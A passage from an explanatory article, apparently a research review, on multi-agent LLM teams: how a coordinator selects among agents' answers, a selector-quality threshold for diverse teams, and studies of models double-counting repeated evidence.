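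The coordinator lowered accuracy on both benchmarks until the override rule corrected it. On MATH, the rule changed 13.8% of the answers. It turned 3.2% of all answers from right to wrong, and the change in accuracy implies that it corrected about 4.6%. On these benchmarks, a developer could drop the coordinator and take the top-scoring answer with almost no loss of accuracy. That would cut token use per problem from 4,700 to 2,100 on MATH and from 1,900 to 1,200 on LegalBench.

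An even simpler option is to use the practice questions to find the best agent and ask only that one. Li and colleagues don't include this baseline, but it did well in *Wavering Oracles* (2026), where the best single model scored 95.3%. Picking the most common answer among seven models gave 88.6% accuracy, while choosing among their answers by each model's estimated reliability in the subject gave 96.2%.

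The test of the disclosure rule is suggestive but small. On GPQA, the coordinator scored 40.00% with the standard summary, 40.00% when it also saw summaries of the agents' reasoning, and 36.67% when it saw their full responses. These percentages are impossible with all 198 questions, so the test must have used a subset, and the difference is at most six answers. Siboni and colleagues found a much larger effect in the same direction when they put senders' reasoning and answers back beside the evidence.

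### What isolation costs

DarkForest needs labelled questions similar to those it will be used on. Li and colleagues used between 50 and 114 per benchmark. That is enough for a rough estimate of each agent's reliability. But three agents can form seven patterns of support, and five can form 31, so many patterns will be too rare to measure. Reliability can also change when a developer updates a model or users start asking different questions.

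The system also needs answers that software can match. Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to match, but two correct computer programs may share hardly any text. Essays and research plans are harder still because they have no standard form.

The main drawback is that agents can't build on each other's work. Most of Park's teams with a shared log solved one game that no solo agent had solved. In that game, DarkForest's coordinator would have had no right answer to choose and would have had to find one alone. The summary is equally unsuitable for hidden profiles, where agents need each other's facts. Chu and Shen were able to predict such losses in a task about combining sensor readings. Their formula for the information lost by sending only probabilities closely matched the actual loss in nine settings with Qwen3.5-27B.

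### Right answers that the team fails to choose

Li and colleagues designed DarkForest because teams often fail to report a right answer that one of their agents has found. On MATH, every baseline scored well below the share of problems that at least one agent had solved alone. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) measured this gap for four ways of organising a team, with 7,350 medical cases for each. In 13.1% to 14.4% of cases, depending on the method, at least one agent initially produced a right answer but the team did not report it.

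Part of such a gap can be luck. If three agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 58% of the time, but a selector couldn't tell from their answers which one. The gap is therefore an upper limit on what better selection could gain.

Sometimes choosing among separate answers can barely improve on taking the first one. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) examined 594 sets of five answers to GPQA questions from Qwen3.6-35B, a 2026 model. All five answers agreed in 87.5% of the sets, and a perfect selector could have improved on the first answer in only 18. A language model acting as selector corrected the first answer in 5 of those 18 sets but replaced 15 of the 283 first answers that were right. As with removing messages, selecting an answer helps only if it fixes more errors than it introduces.

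### How good a selector must be

*When Agents Disagree* turns this into a model of when a diverse team is worth having, called the selection bottleneck. It defines the quality of a selector as

s = (quality of the chosen answer − average quality of the answers) / (quality of the best answer − average quality of the answers)

where each quality is an average over many tasks. A selector that picks at random has an s of 0, and one that always finds the best answer has an s of 1. Rearranging gives

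quality of the chosen answer = average + s × (best − average)

A mixed team usually includes weaker models, so its average answer is worse than that of a team made up of copies of the strongest model. But its best answer may be better. The mixed team wins if s is above the point where the two teams are equal:

threshold = (quality of the strongest model − average of the mixed team) / (best of the mixed team − average of the mixed team)

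Suppose the strongest model's answers average 80 points, the mixed team's answers average 70, and the best answer in each mixed set averages 90. The threshold for s is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5. A selector with an s of 0.3 would get 76 points from the mixed team, so the developer would do better to use only the strongest model.

This assumes that a selector gains nothing by choosing among copies of one model, which is often false. Park's solo agents all ran the same model, but a few solved the game FT09 while most failed. If the best of several copies averaged 85 points in the example, the threshold would rise to 0.67, because a good selector would improve both teams.

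The paper's main experiment used 42 tasks, ranging from coding to ethics and creative writing. Judges compared the final answer from each team of three agents with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the two were equally good.

| Team and method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku; judges pick | 0.929 | 0.726 |
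| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; judges pick | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; agents vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; a model merges the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Opus; judges pick | 0.512 | 0.500 |

The original judges also picked the answers in the conditions labelled "judges pick", so they were partly grading their own choices. The independent judges picked none of the answers, so the last column is more trustworthy. Its differences are much smaller, but its ranking is nearly the same, with only the vote and the three copies of Opus, both close to 0.5, swapping places. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both behind their companies' current models.

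Diversity helped when judges picked an answer but made no difference when agents voted. The vote may have been close to random, since three agents that each vote for their own answer produce a tie. Merging the answers did worst, although it had beaten picking one on everyday instructions in the original Mixture-of-Agents study.

These results fit the model but don't test its threshold. The researchers estimated a threshold of about 0.57 from an eight-task pilot, and did not directly measure s for the selectors in the main experiment. They also did not compare GPT-5.4 or Gemini alone with Opus. The judges may have preferred GPT-5.4 or Gemini to Opus, in which case a single model could have matched the mixed team.

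The team with Haiku, the weakest model, did surprisingly well. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) shows that when two models' average accuracy is fixed, each extra point of difference in their accuracy reduces the maximum gain from selecting between their answers, rather than always using the better model, by half a point. Two models at 70% allow a gain of up to 30 points, while models at 80% and 60% allow only 20. *When Agents Disagree* suggests that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognise. But the team with Haiku also lacked GPT-5.4, so the experiment can't isolate Haiku's effect.

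### Counting the same evidence twice

A coordinator can also choose wrongly because it mistakes repetition for confirmation, like the team that counted one inspection report three times. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and ten messages restate a single report that is right 65% of the time. The claim's probability should rise to 65%, but a coordinator that treats the messages as independent will put it at 99.8%. In simulations, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) found that combining reports as if they were independent gave rapidly worse results as the number of reports from one source grew.

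Gao and colleagues tested language models for this mistake in *Copies or Sources?* (October 2026). They compared the models' conclusions with an exact calculation based on independent sensors, and included both copies and model-written summaries of earlier reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali write in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) that the results of this and similar studies depend on the model and the setting. Telling a model where reports came from could also make it give too little weight to documents that were distinct. At even odds, the effect was about one to three percentage points.

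Shao and colleagues ran their own test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model had to estimate the probability of a hidden yes-or-no fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. Every report was right 65% of the time, but the researchers varied how strongly reports from one source depended on each other. The correct weight for three agreeing reports from one source changes accordingly:

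| Correlation between reports from one source | Three reports are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1 |

The prompt stated the correlation and the other numbers needed for the calculation. Opus 5.5 and Sol were almost always within 0.001 of the exact probability, so they did not double count. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source at every level of correlation, while GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting odds.

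Telling the model to count each source only once made Opus 5.5 and Sol much less accurate when reports from one source were independent. They followed the instruction, discarded good evidence and ended up about 21 percentage points from the correct probability on a typical question. The instruction also hurt Haiku in that case, but helped it when the reports were fully dependent. A developer should therefore test such an instruction on the model that will receive it.

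Real messages rarely show how strongly their sources depend on each other. When Shao and colleagues withheld the exact numbers and described the dependence in words, Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases, and Sol did so in 435. This standard is harsh because the models no longer had all the information used to calculate the exact answer.

Repetition can make models more likely to accept a false claim, especially when the wording varies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) showed models false claims about invented people, with news reports supporting the claims. A Gemini Pro model accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three identical reports attributed to different outlets, and 100% after three reports with different wording. Telling models about the copying made some more cautious but had no clear effect on others. Agents usually reword what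 they pass on, so a filter that deletes only identical messages would miss most of the repetition in a team.

Recognising that evidence has a common source may not stop a model from overcounting it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several papers from a single clinical trial, even though they could recognise that the papers were related.

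DarkForest agents never read each other's messages, so they can't repeat one another's claims and cause them to be counted twice. But two agents with web access could still rely on the same mistaken page. The correlation discount reflects how often agents have erred together in the past, and the standard summary doesn't include the sources of the current answer. Adding each agent's sources to the summary would let the coordinator see when two votes rely on the same page.
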